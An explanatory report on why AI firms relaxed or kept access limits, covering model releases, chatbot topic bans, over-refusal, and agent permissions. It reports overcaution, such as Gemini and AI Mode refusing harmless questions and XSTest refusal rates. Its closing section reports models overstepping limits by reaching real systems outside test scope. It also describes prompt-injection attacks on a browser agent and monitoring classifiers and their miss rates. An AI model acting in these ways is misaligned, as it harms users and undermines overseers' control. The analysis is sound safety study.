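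OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives a slightly more specific reason, that the company had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. By then it had stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3. Many were doing things OpenAI hadn't expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. This supports OpenAI's claim that it had learned something from the private test. Neither announcement gives the share of misuse that OpenAI's systems caught, so outsiders can't tell how much those systems had improved.

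The same retrospective contains better evidence about a smaller restriction, the limit on the length of GPT-3's answers. OpenAI had set this limit because it expected propagandists to use the model for long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study with longer answers and found that the limit had little effect on policy violations. Short posts that drew attention to misleading material might be the greater risk. OpenAI did not need any improvement in technology to run this test.

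To prevent spam, OpenAI also capped how quickly customers could send requests. Customers found that the caps helped them control their spending too, so some might still want them if spam stopped being a problem. That would be a sensible reason to keep a spending limit, but OpenAI could then let each customer choose their own.

### DALL·E 2: payment came before open sign-up

OpenAI first showed DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then admitted 1,000 people a week from April 2022. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), it began inviting a million people from the waiting list. Admitting that many at the earlier rate would have taken about 19 years. In September it let anyone sign up and relaxed a separate rule on editing faces.

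OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits the removal of the waitlist that September to what the company had learned from real use. OpenAI had made its filters better at rejecting requests for sexual and violent images, and had developed new ways to detect and stop misuse. This explanation is plausible, because users try things that testers would not think of, and OpenAI could observe this use.

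But the largest expansion had come in the summer, when OpenAI started charging. Users got some free credits each month and could buy 115 more for $15. OpenAI wrote in its timeline that the paid version "enabled onboarding over 1 million users". When OpenAI opened sign-up in September, DALL·E already had more than 1.5 million users making over two million images a day. Charging evidently helped determine how fast OpenAI admitted people from the waiting list, though safety may have determined when it ended the list.

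OpenAI's rivals were also opening access to their models. VentureBeat noted that Midjourney, another image generator, had begun an open test in mid-July and that Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August. Both could take customers from OpenAI, but Stable Diffusion's code and weights were also public, so people could run it on their own computers and remove its filter. After August, keeping somebody on DALL·E's waiting list did much less to stop them making a harmful image.

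OpenAI's decision in September therefore fits at least three explanations. Its filters had improved, it faced commercial pressure because it risked losing users to Stable Diffusion, and Stable Diffusion had also made its waiting list less useful as a barrier to misuse.

### LaMDA: Google changed how much risk it would take

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but let only a small number of people try it. Such models made false statements and could produce racist or sexist text. In January 2023 a Google spokesperson said the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

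OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald and based partly on a company slide presentation, a council of senior Google executives met within two weeks to discuss the company's AI plans. Chief executive Sundar Pichai declared a "code red", and Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. According to the version in Khaleej Times, Google also created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. Google also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

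In March 2023 Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to people in the US and Britain who joined a waiting list.

The slides are unusually good evidence because Google wrote them for its own managers. They show that Google kept accuracy and safety as priorities for a planned chatbot in its search engine but lowered its standard for other products, where it would try to reduce hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. In the threshold rule for classifiers, this amounts to changing the weights given to errors, and it would have let more products through even if LaMDA had been no more reliable than before.

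Employees described the same pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing interviews with six current and former Google and Meta staff, reported that attention to ChatGPT was pushing both companies to move faster, potentially at the expense of safety.

Google may also have learned from ChatGPT, which millions of people were using and many evidently found useful despite its mistakes. This was a reason to think Google had overestimated how much a chatbot's mistakes would harm its reputation. It was weaker evidence that the mistakes would be harmless at Google, which had far more users than OpenAI.

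Competition best explains why Google stopped holding LaMDA back, but it doesn't explain why Google had held it back for so long. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) told a Stanford audience that the company had "for sure messed up" some eight years earlier by underinvesting in AI and not taking it seriously enough. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things.

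Of Brin's two explanations, fear seems to fit 2021 and 2022 better than underinvestment, because Google had a working chatbot and did not release it. However, Brin was speaking three years later, when ChatGPT's success was well known. Fear of embarrassment is not the same as habit, either. Google earned $149 billion from search, and people who stopped trusting its answers might have gone elsewhere. The slides also listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks, and a better filter for offensive text would have done little to reduce the antitrust risk.

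### AlphaFold 3: drug discovery and the rules of publishing

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in the journal Nature in May 2024. It could predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. Nature normally expects researchers to share their code so that others can check the work, but it published this paper with only a written outline of the program. Scientists could use a free website for non-commercial research, but it limited the number of daily predictions and offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so they couldn't use it to test a new drug of their own.

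Pushmeet Kohli, who led Google DeepMind's scientific research, gave Nature an openly commercial reason for the restrictions, saying the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. The company had also consulted biosecurity experts, and the limit on small molecules could conceivably hinder someone studying a poison. But safety does not easily explain the ban on commercial use, since a large drug company is easier to vet than most academics.

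Hundreds of scientists signed a letter protesting that they couldn't check or build on the results. Days after the paper came out, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics who applied could get the weights.

Other groups had been building their own versions, and the start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September. Google DeepMind had made its promise four months earlier, so that release can't have caused it, and the protest is a much better explanation. Chai-1 could still have encouraged the company to keep the promise. It kept the commercial limits after giving way on the code, so the final terms still matched the reason Kohli had given in May.

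### When safeguards and rivals arrive together

Two companies could withhold identical image generators for different reasons. One will open its model as soon as its filter passes a test, and the other as soon as a competitor opens a similar model. If both filters pass in July and a competitor launches in August, both companies' models may be public by September. An outsider who knows only the dates can't tell which company was waiting for the test and which for the competitor.

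Confounding is greatest for GPT-3 and DALL·E 2. In both cases OpenAI had better safeguards and new competitors, so it is hard to tell which led to the change in access. OpenAI would have had reason to emphasise the safeguards whichever mattered more. What came just before the change therefore does little to separate the two explanations, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Rivals or copies appeared before the release in all five cases, but this is weak evidence that competition, rather than better safeguards, led companies to open their models. The restrictions lasted between six and 22 months, and in a fast-moving industry somebody will usually launch a similar product in that time, whether or not it influences the decision to release. A more informative case would be one in which a company improved its safeguards and opened its model while it still had no serious competitor, but none of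 the five fits this description.

GPT-2 and LaMDA are easier to interpret because there is evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI published a detection target and missed it, and Google's slides recorded a lower standard. For GPT-3 and DALL·E 2, the most useful missing records are OpenAI's conditions for opening each model and the dates on which it set and met them. If a filter failed a test in June and passed the same test in September, and the model opened a week later, the safeguard probably mattered. If managers made the test easier in August, pressure from a rival is a more likely cause of the release.

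Launch schedules would also show whether OpenAI had chosen September for DALL·E's open sign-up before Stable Diffusion came out. If it had, Stable Diffusion's release can't have been the reason, though OpenAI might have expected it. Records of computing capacity would show whether the company could have served more people sooner.

OpenAI could also have learned a lot by comparing the groups of users it admitted at different times. Suppose 2% of the people who joined DALL·E in April made a forbidden image in their first week, but only 0.5% of those who joined in August did. That would suggest the filters had improved, provided both groups had tried equally hard, which the company could have checked by counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones. OpenAI chose early users partly because it trusted them, so a fall in misuse after the public arrived would be especially convincing evidence.

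Courts can force companies to hand over records they would not otherwise publish. Fortune (2023) reports that in its antitrust case against Google, the US Justice Department argued that Google moved from hesitation about AI to a "code red" once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and plans for ChatGPT in Bing became public. The department was trying to prove that Google illegally dominated search, so it had an interest in showing that only a competitor could make Google act. The emails and minutes behind such an argument are better evidence than the argument itself, particularly any that show a company delaying a launch over a failed safety test while a rival was taking its customers.

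## Limits on topics and images in chatbots

Even after a company opens a model to everyone, it usually still blocks some subjects and kinds of images. Outsiders can study these limits more easily than they can study a withheld model, because anyone with an account can type a forbidden request and see what happens.

| Limit | Began | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Editing photos of real faces in DALL·E 2 | 2022 | Ended on 19 September 2022 |
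| Pictures of people in Gemini | Paused on 22 February 2024 | Returned in August 2024, at first for paying users |
| Pictures of public figures in ChatGPT | Before 2025 | Loosened in March 2025 |
| Election questions in Gemini | Announced in December 2023 | Loosened in the US by September 2026, but still in force in Brazil that month |
| Erotica in ChatGPT | Before 2025 | OpenAI promised to allow it from December 2025, but had set no launch date by September 2026 |

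### Pictures of people

In the summer of 2022, DALL·E 2 could generate realistic faces of people who did not exist, but OpenAI banned users from uploading any photo that might show a real person. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) attributes the ban to fear of misuse such as deepfakes. OpenAI ended the ban on 19 September. In its message to users, reproduced in Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022), OpenAI mentioned people who wanted to try hairstyles on themselves and a surgeon who used DALL·E to help patients picture their results. It credited the change to "improvements in our safety system".

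Those improvements can't have solved the whole problem, because a filter can recognise a face but can't tell from a photo whether the person in it agreed to the upload. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Begins Allowing Users To Edit Faces With DALL-E 2*, OpenAI claimed to have reduced the potential harm from deepfakes and from attempts to make sexual, political and violent content. In effect, it stopped rejecting all photos of real faces and relied more on catching harmful uses of them. A user could now change the background of a family photo, but the filters should still block an attempt to turn it into pornography.

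Better detection probably helped, though OpenAI published no error rates. OpenAI also had to accept that its filters would miss some harmful images, such as an unremarkable but realistic fake picture of someone's neighbour at a burglary. By then, people could already make such pictures with Stable Diffusion.

Google paused image generation in Gemini after users complained about its pictures of people. It had added such pictures to the chatbot at the start of February 2024, and users soon found that Gemini drew historical figures, including German soldiers of the Nazi era, as racially diverse. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reports that Google admitted the problem on a Wednesday and announced the pause the next day.

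In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's senior vice president Raghavan (2024) said the company would work on accuracy during the pause. He gave two causes, quoted in BW Businessworld. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests.

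Google had a technical reason for a pause, because it couldn't simply remove the tuning. Image models without such guidance tend to reproduce stereotypes from their training data. The pause also blocked harmless pictures, such as a woman riding a bicycle, presumably because Google couldn't predict which requests would go wrong.

Google promised an improved version soon, but took six months to restore the feature, using a newer model called Imagen 3. It still didn't let Gemini make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children. Raghavan had said he couldn't promise that Gemini would never embarrass the company again, so Google wasn't waiting for a perfect model. But it hadn't said how good the replacement had to be, and outsiders can't tell how much of the six months Google spent on repairs and how much on waiting for the controversy to fade.

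OpenAI more clearly changed its mind about what is acceptable in March 2025. Its earlier image model, DALL·E 3, was designed to refuse requests that asked for a public figure by name. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, it allowed pictures of adult public figures and let people ask to be excluded. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, said that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm, and that it didn't want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection.

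OpenAI stopped deciding who counts as a public figure and left it to the people depicted to opt out. It didn't claim that face recognition had improved, and no such improvement could have settled who counts as a public figure. A senator's staff can easily send an opt-out request, but a village councillor may not know that the option exists.

### Gemini and elections

In March 2024 Google told Indian users that it was restricting election questions in Gemini "out of an abundance of caution", according to The Guardian's *Google’s AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024). TechCrunch reported that Google was introducing the limits worldwide, and that questions about parties, candidates or politicians now produced a preset message. TechCrunch linked the limits to worries that people might use Gemini as a weapon and that its answers might be wrong. India had just told technology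 firms to get government permission before launching new AI models, but the US limits were already in force, so this can't explain them.

A year later, the 2024 elections were over but the limits remained. All Global News' *Gemini's Political Question Limits* (2025) describes TechCrunch tests in which Gemini often declined political questions that Claude, Meta AI and ChatGPT consistently answered. Best of AI's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (2025) adds that Gemini at first gave outdated information about who the US president and vice president were. Google blamed confusion over Donald Trump's nonconsecutive terms and said it was working on a correction.

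Accuracy was therefore a real problem, and it still is. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* cites research in which chatbots gave wrong answers to 34% of questions about Scotland's May 2026 election, including questions about its date. States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six US states and found that Google's AI mentioned the state's official website in 55.6% of its answers and ChatGPT in 39.4%. Answers about candidates were often incomplete.

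These mistakes mostly concern facts that change, such as who is standing and what identification voters need. They could justify limiting questions about these facts until the chatbot has a reliable source, but not refusing to discuss a politician's career. Google's rule covered both kinds of question because it was based on topic.

By September 2026 Google could get some of the changing facts about US elections from Democracy Works, a non-profit that collects polling locations and similar details from election officials. The non-profit's *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) reported on 9 September that Google Search would offer this information and that the Gemini app would get it soon. A day later, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as opening up to questions about the midterms, although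 a new study had found nearly a third of their voting answers incomplete or outdated. Google was evidently relaxing Gemini's limits before the errors had disappeared.

Jornal JÁ's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reports that in Brazil that same week, Google was still blocking Gemini's answers about candidates and the electoral calendar, to keep it from spreading outdated or false information. Brazil's electoral court publishes official lists of candidates and dates, so Google could probably have supplied Gemini with those too. The remaining obstacle would then be connecting and checking the data, unless Google was also worried about Brazilian law or being blamed for a mistake.

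Google's wish to avoid blame is probably the best explanation for the broad rule of 2025, because many more people would have noticed a false answer about a candidate than a refusal. Habit may also have contributed, since Google had called the limit a precaution without saying what would end it. Outsiders have no record of whether anyone reviewed it.

### Who won in 2020?

A few days before the midterms, another Google product, the Search chatbot AI Mode, would not say who won the 2020 presidential election. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, reports that AI Mode sent users to official websites, while the Gemini app named Joe Biden. AI Mode did name Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024, which led some people to suspect that Google was trying to please the president.

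Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, reports that Google attributed the failure to answer to a technical gap. According to the company, AI Mode checks answers about recent elections against news coverage or Associated Press results, and answers about older ones against historical records. Google said that the 2020 election and the 2022 Senate races fell into neither group.

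Some of the evidence supports Google's account. Minutes before posting the 2020 refusal, the same user had posted a refusal to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election. She last ran in 2022, so the gap Google described could explain that refusal, but a wish to flatter Trump would not. The account also fits the correct answers for 2016 and 2024. It doesn't explain why people who connected through other countries got Biden's name, though Google may have applied the checks only in the US.

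AI Mode was naming Biden again by the evening of 28 October, less than a day after the first screenshots, so the fault was easy to repair once somebody had noticed it. If Google's account is right, AI Mode was designed to withhold an answer it couldn't verify. That design is sensible for a question about tomorrow's polling hours, but here it produced a wrongful refusal.

### Age prediction and adult content

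In 2021 OpenAI said it prohibited adult content because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful from acceptable use. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. By then the company was treating the user's age as the main obstacle. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was building a system to judge whether a user was over 18, and that anyone whose age it couldn't confirm would get the restricted version.

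OpenAI began introducing its age-prediction system in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to material such as gore, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. An adult wrongly identified as under 18 can prove their age by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

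OpenAI's explanation gives no error rates, but journalists have reported two. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives an error rate of about 10%, apparently for users of all ages. The 12% figure is more useful because it measures the mistake that would expose children to erotica.

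ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so an error rate of 12% would let 12 million of them through, and a rate of 1% would still let through a million. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

OpenAI could catch more minors by requiring stronger evidence before it treats someone as an adult, but this would also put more adults in the teenage version, which some already found insulting. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes their annoyance at having to give more personal details to correct a chatbot's mistake. The threshold rule still favours a strict setting, because an adult can reverse the error with a selfie, while OpenAI can't undo a child's exposure.

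OpenAI could have offered erotica without relying on predictions. It already had Persona, and could have required every user who wanted erotica to pass an identity check. Some teenagers would have borrowed a parent's documents, and many adults would have refused to link their name to such conversations. Still, the prediction system's error rate was an obstacle only to a design that relied on predictions.

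The company had another technical problem, which better age checks wouldn't have helped with. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.

The plan also drew objections unrelated to detection. In January OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it, partly because erotic chats might make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Some investors doubted that a product with little commercial promise was worth the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

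OpenAI's public explanation changed as the launch slipped. The company first moved the date from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again to concentrate on what a spokesperson called "a higher priority for more users", as Android Authority (2026) reports. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely, saying it first wanted to research the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature still had no launch date and the existing limits applied.

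OpenAI probably dropped its plans for a ChatGPT adult mode because of concerns about its reputation and a weak business case. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. The accuracy of age detection also mattered, and mistakes carried more legal risk because several states had passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for adult material. A working check could have satisfied such laws, but even a perfect one would not have resolved the advisers' worries about adult users or persuaded the investors.

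OpenAI has kept the age prediction system, which was meant to help loosen one limit, but so far the system has done more to enforce others. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed anyone the system judges to be under 18 in a separate product, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Gemini's refusal of harmless image requests is an example of over-refusal, which researchers measure with questions that only look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 such questions, including how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Without the standard instructions that Meta had supplied with the model, the figure fell to 14%, so more than half of the refusals came from a few paragraphs of text that anyone could delete.

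A larger test, *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024), found that models which refused more harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones. Much of the difference between developers therefore came from where they set the threshold for refusal, rather than from how well their models could tell the two kinds of request apart.

More recent figures depend heavily on which requests researchers choose. Anthropic's final classifier system refused 0.05% of live traffic, while in tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions.

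### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed how its models handle such questions when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier training taught a model to judge the request and then either help fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes training that instead judges the answer, multiplying a score for safety by a score for helpfulness.

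Suppose somebody asks how much energy it takes to ignite a particular firework mixture. They may be planning a display or building a bomb. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and multiplying the two gives 0. A refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles and refers the user to the manufacturer's instructions, without giving the figures, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.6. These scores are invented, but they show why the model learns to give the partial answer.

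Varying the answer can remove a limit that better filtering could not. A filter that reads only the text can either block a dual-use question or answer it for everyone who asks, but a model that can vary its answer has another choice. In an invented example, two out of 100 people who ask a question intend harm. Refusing an honest user does 1 unit of harm, and fully helping a criminal does 100.

| Response | Harm to 98 honest users | Harm from 2 criminals | Total |
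|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Answer fully | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Answer in general terms | 19.6 | 10 | 29.6 |

Under the assumptions in the last row, an honest user loses only 0.2 units by getting a general answer, and a criminal who gets one does 5 units of harm. Refusal is then no longer the best policy, even though nobody has become better at detecting criminals.

Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than OpenAI's earlier model o3 on dual-use questions, and that its remaining mistakes were less serious. GPT-5 was also more capable, which could account for some of the difference, but the researchers found similar benefits when they trained comparable models with the two methods.

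The method fails when the useful part of an answer is also the dangerous part. A virologist who needs an exact laboratory procedure gains little from general principles, so still needs some form of trusted access. An attacker can also combine many harmless partial answers, as the testers of Fable 5.1 did with help from a weaker model.

Withholding only the risky details would have suited many of Gemini's election questions. Google could have let the chatbot describe a candidate's record and link to an official site for the voting date, instead of sending a preset refusal to both questions. This approach would be much less useful for erotica in ChatGPT, because the critics inside OpenAI objected to the whole product rather than to a few dangerous details.

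## Limits on what AI agents may do

AI agents act through tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent can delete a file or send an email before its user notices. Developers therefore limit which websites an agent may open, which files it may change and which commands it may run, and they specify when it must ask a person first.

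### Why prompt injection justifies limits

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the web page it is reading as text. It may therefore follow instructions hidden in a page, email or document as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which the agent read an email with instructions to delete the user's messages, supposedly for security reasons, and deleted them without asking.

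Vetting customers helps when the user might be a criminal, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker is whoever wrote the page and the user is the victim. Developers can't check the web in advance either, since any page, advertisement or attachment could contain an attack.

A developer whose agent may miss some attacks can still limit the damage. If the agent can't open a bank's website, an attacker can't trick it into emptying an account there, and a confirmation prompt gives the user a chance to stop a suspicious action. These limits respond to a technical constraint, but how strict they need to be depends partly on how often attacks succeed, which developers can measure.

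### Claude in Chrome, from 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic opened its browser agent, then called Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan in August 2025. It had tested the agent against 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios, which succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The company also blocked financial, adult and pirate sites, and looked for testers who didn't use their computers for anything safety-critical.

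Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Anthropic agreed that the rate was too high for a general release, but aimed only to get it "much closer to zero".

It then widened access in stages:

| Date | Who could use the agent | Test | Attacks that succeeded without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
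|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 prepared attacks | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker, against Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| By late August 2026 | Subscribers on every paid plan | Attacks from professional testers, against Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The tests differ, so the table can't show how much safer the agent became. The November results include a better comparison, because Anthropic also tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with both the old and the improved safeguards. The attack success rate fell from 10.7% to 2.0%. Only the safeguards changed, so they became better at stopping these attacks. However, Anthropic didn't publish how often they interfered with harmless browsing.

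An attack success rate of 1.4% is still a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attack has an independent 11.2% chance of success, an attacker is more likely than not to succeed at least once in six attempts. At 1.4%, that takes 50 attempts, which is still feasible for someone who can send email. Anthropic said that a 1% rate was a meaningful risk and that nobody had solved the problem.

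By mid-2026 Anthropic was reporting that a combination of known attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 less than 0.08% of the time. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack on the company's original test succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. The company retired that test and adopted a harder one.

On the harder test, 16.7% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, compared with 17.6% without them. The agent was therefore much weaker against skilled attackers than the 1.4% figure suggested when Anthropic gave every Max subscriber access. The newer safeguards reduced the rate on the same test to zero for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5.

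Access grew in step with the published figures. Each time, Anthropic improved the safeguards and tested them before letting more people in, as one would expect if the limit were technical. But it never stated a target rate beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether 1.4% met a standard it had already set or whether it decided after seeing the result that 1.4% was good enough. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry, because other browser agents were already appearing, as it noted at the start of the pilot.

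The general release also requires less user approval. The agent can approve actions that a classifier rates as safe and consistent with the user's request, though users can switch this off. The rule on purchases, however, became stricter. During the pilot, the agent asked before making a purchase, but Anthropic's later permissions guide forbids purchases even if the user agrees. Falling attack rates can't explain this change. Anthropic may have wanted a firm limit on costly mistakes once users were no longer approving every step, or it may have worried about who would pay for them.

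### What happens when people approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, an attentive reviewer should approve 97. To find out whether reviewers are reading the commands, somebody has to include a dangerous one and see whether they reject it.

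In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a programming session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a specially built environment with nothing of their own to lose, so programmers might be more careful with their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the requests with an automatic system.

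Users were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips all permission checks. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and users in the other sessions catch 13.6% of them, as the testers did, human approval would stop only about 10% of all dangerous commands, even though the product asks for permission by default.

The approval rule had become mostly a formality, but the danger it addressed was real, so it was conditional safety clutter, which is worth repairing. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they can evidently be more critical when they have something substantial to review.

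### Isolation and automatic approval

One fix is for agents to ask for permission less often. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, isolating the agent's workspace so that it can work freely inside set boundaries. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. With fewer requests, programmers might pay more attention to each one.

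Isolation has its own limits. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that an agent with permission to edit a project can still damage that project. Each new tool also has to be configured, and a task that requires the internet can't run in complete isolation.

Anthropic's other fix was auto mode, which replaces most requests for approval with a classifier. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no check, because the agent can't do much harm by reading, and programmers can review and undo edits. Riskier actions go through two stages, much as in Constitutional Classifiers++. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whether the user authorised the actions flagged by the first.

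The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and hidden instructions on a page can't reach the classifier directly. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

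Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the full system:

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying. An agent that takes 200 actions would be wrongly blocked about 17 times with the first stage alone, but less than once with both. However, the full system misses nearly three times as many unauthorised actions as the first stage alone. Its measured miss rate is 17%, but this comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

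In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code) may want it to delete the copies on one computer but not those shared with colleagues. Recognising dangerous commands more reliably wouldn't show which copies the programmer meant.

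Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested Claude Code's auto mode while deliberately varying how clearly the user specified the task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and wrongly blocked 19.8% of harmless ones. Because the test was designed around ambiguity, the 81% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Some of the misses may also have been edits to project files, which auto mode allows without checking them with its classifier.

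Auto mode looks better in Anthropic's comparison with paid human testers, where it blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while they stopped only six that it would have allowed. The commands in this comparison were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier than the ambiguous ones in the university test.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the system. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore didn't come only from memorising known attacks.

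There is also some evidence from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, which would explain some of the difference.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other apps would follow. The change followed a good deal of testing, but it also made the product more valuable. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

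The case for auto mode depends on what it replaces. It is probably safer than a programmer who has grown tired after approving dozens of requests, and certainly safer than no check. But Anthropic admits that for somebody who carefully reviews every action, it is "arguably a regression". The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

### Why Anthropic took its evaluations offline

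Anthropic was tightening the limits on agents in its own tests while giving customers' agents more freedom. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake. A few days later, the UK's AISI reported a separate incident in which it had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as was then standard in its cyber tests. The model took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, and some of these actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard.

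Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company then resumed the tests, and that cyber evaluations should have no internet access by default. If a test of an unreleased model needed the internet, Anthropic would work with the outside evaluator to check whether they could "reliably detect and halt" runs that went beyond their scope.

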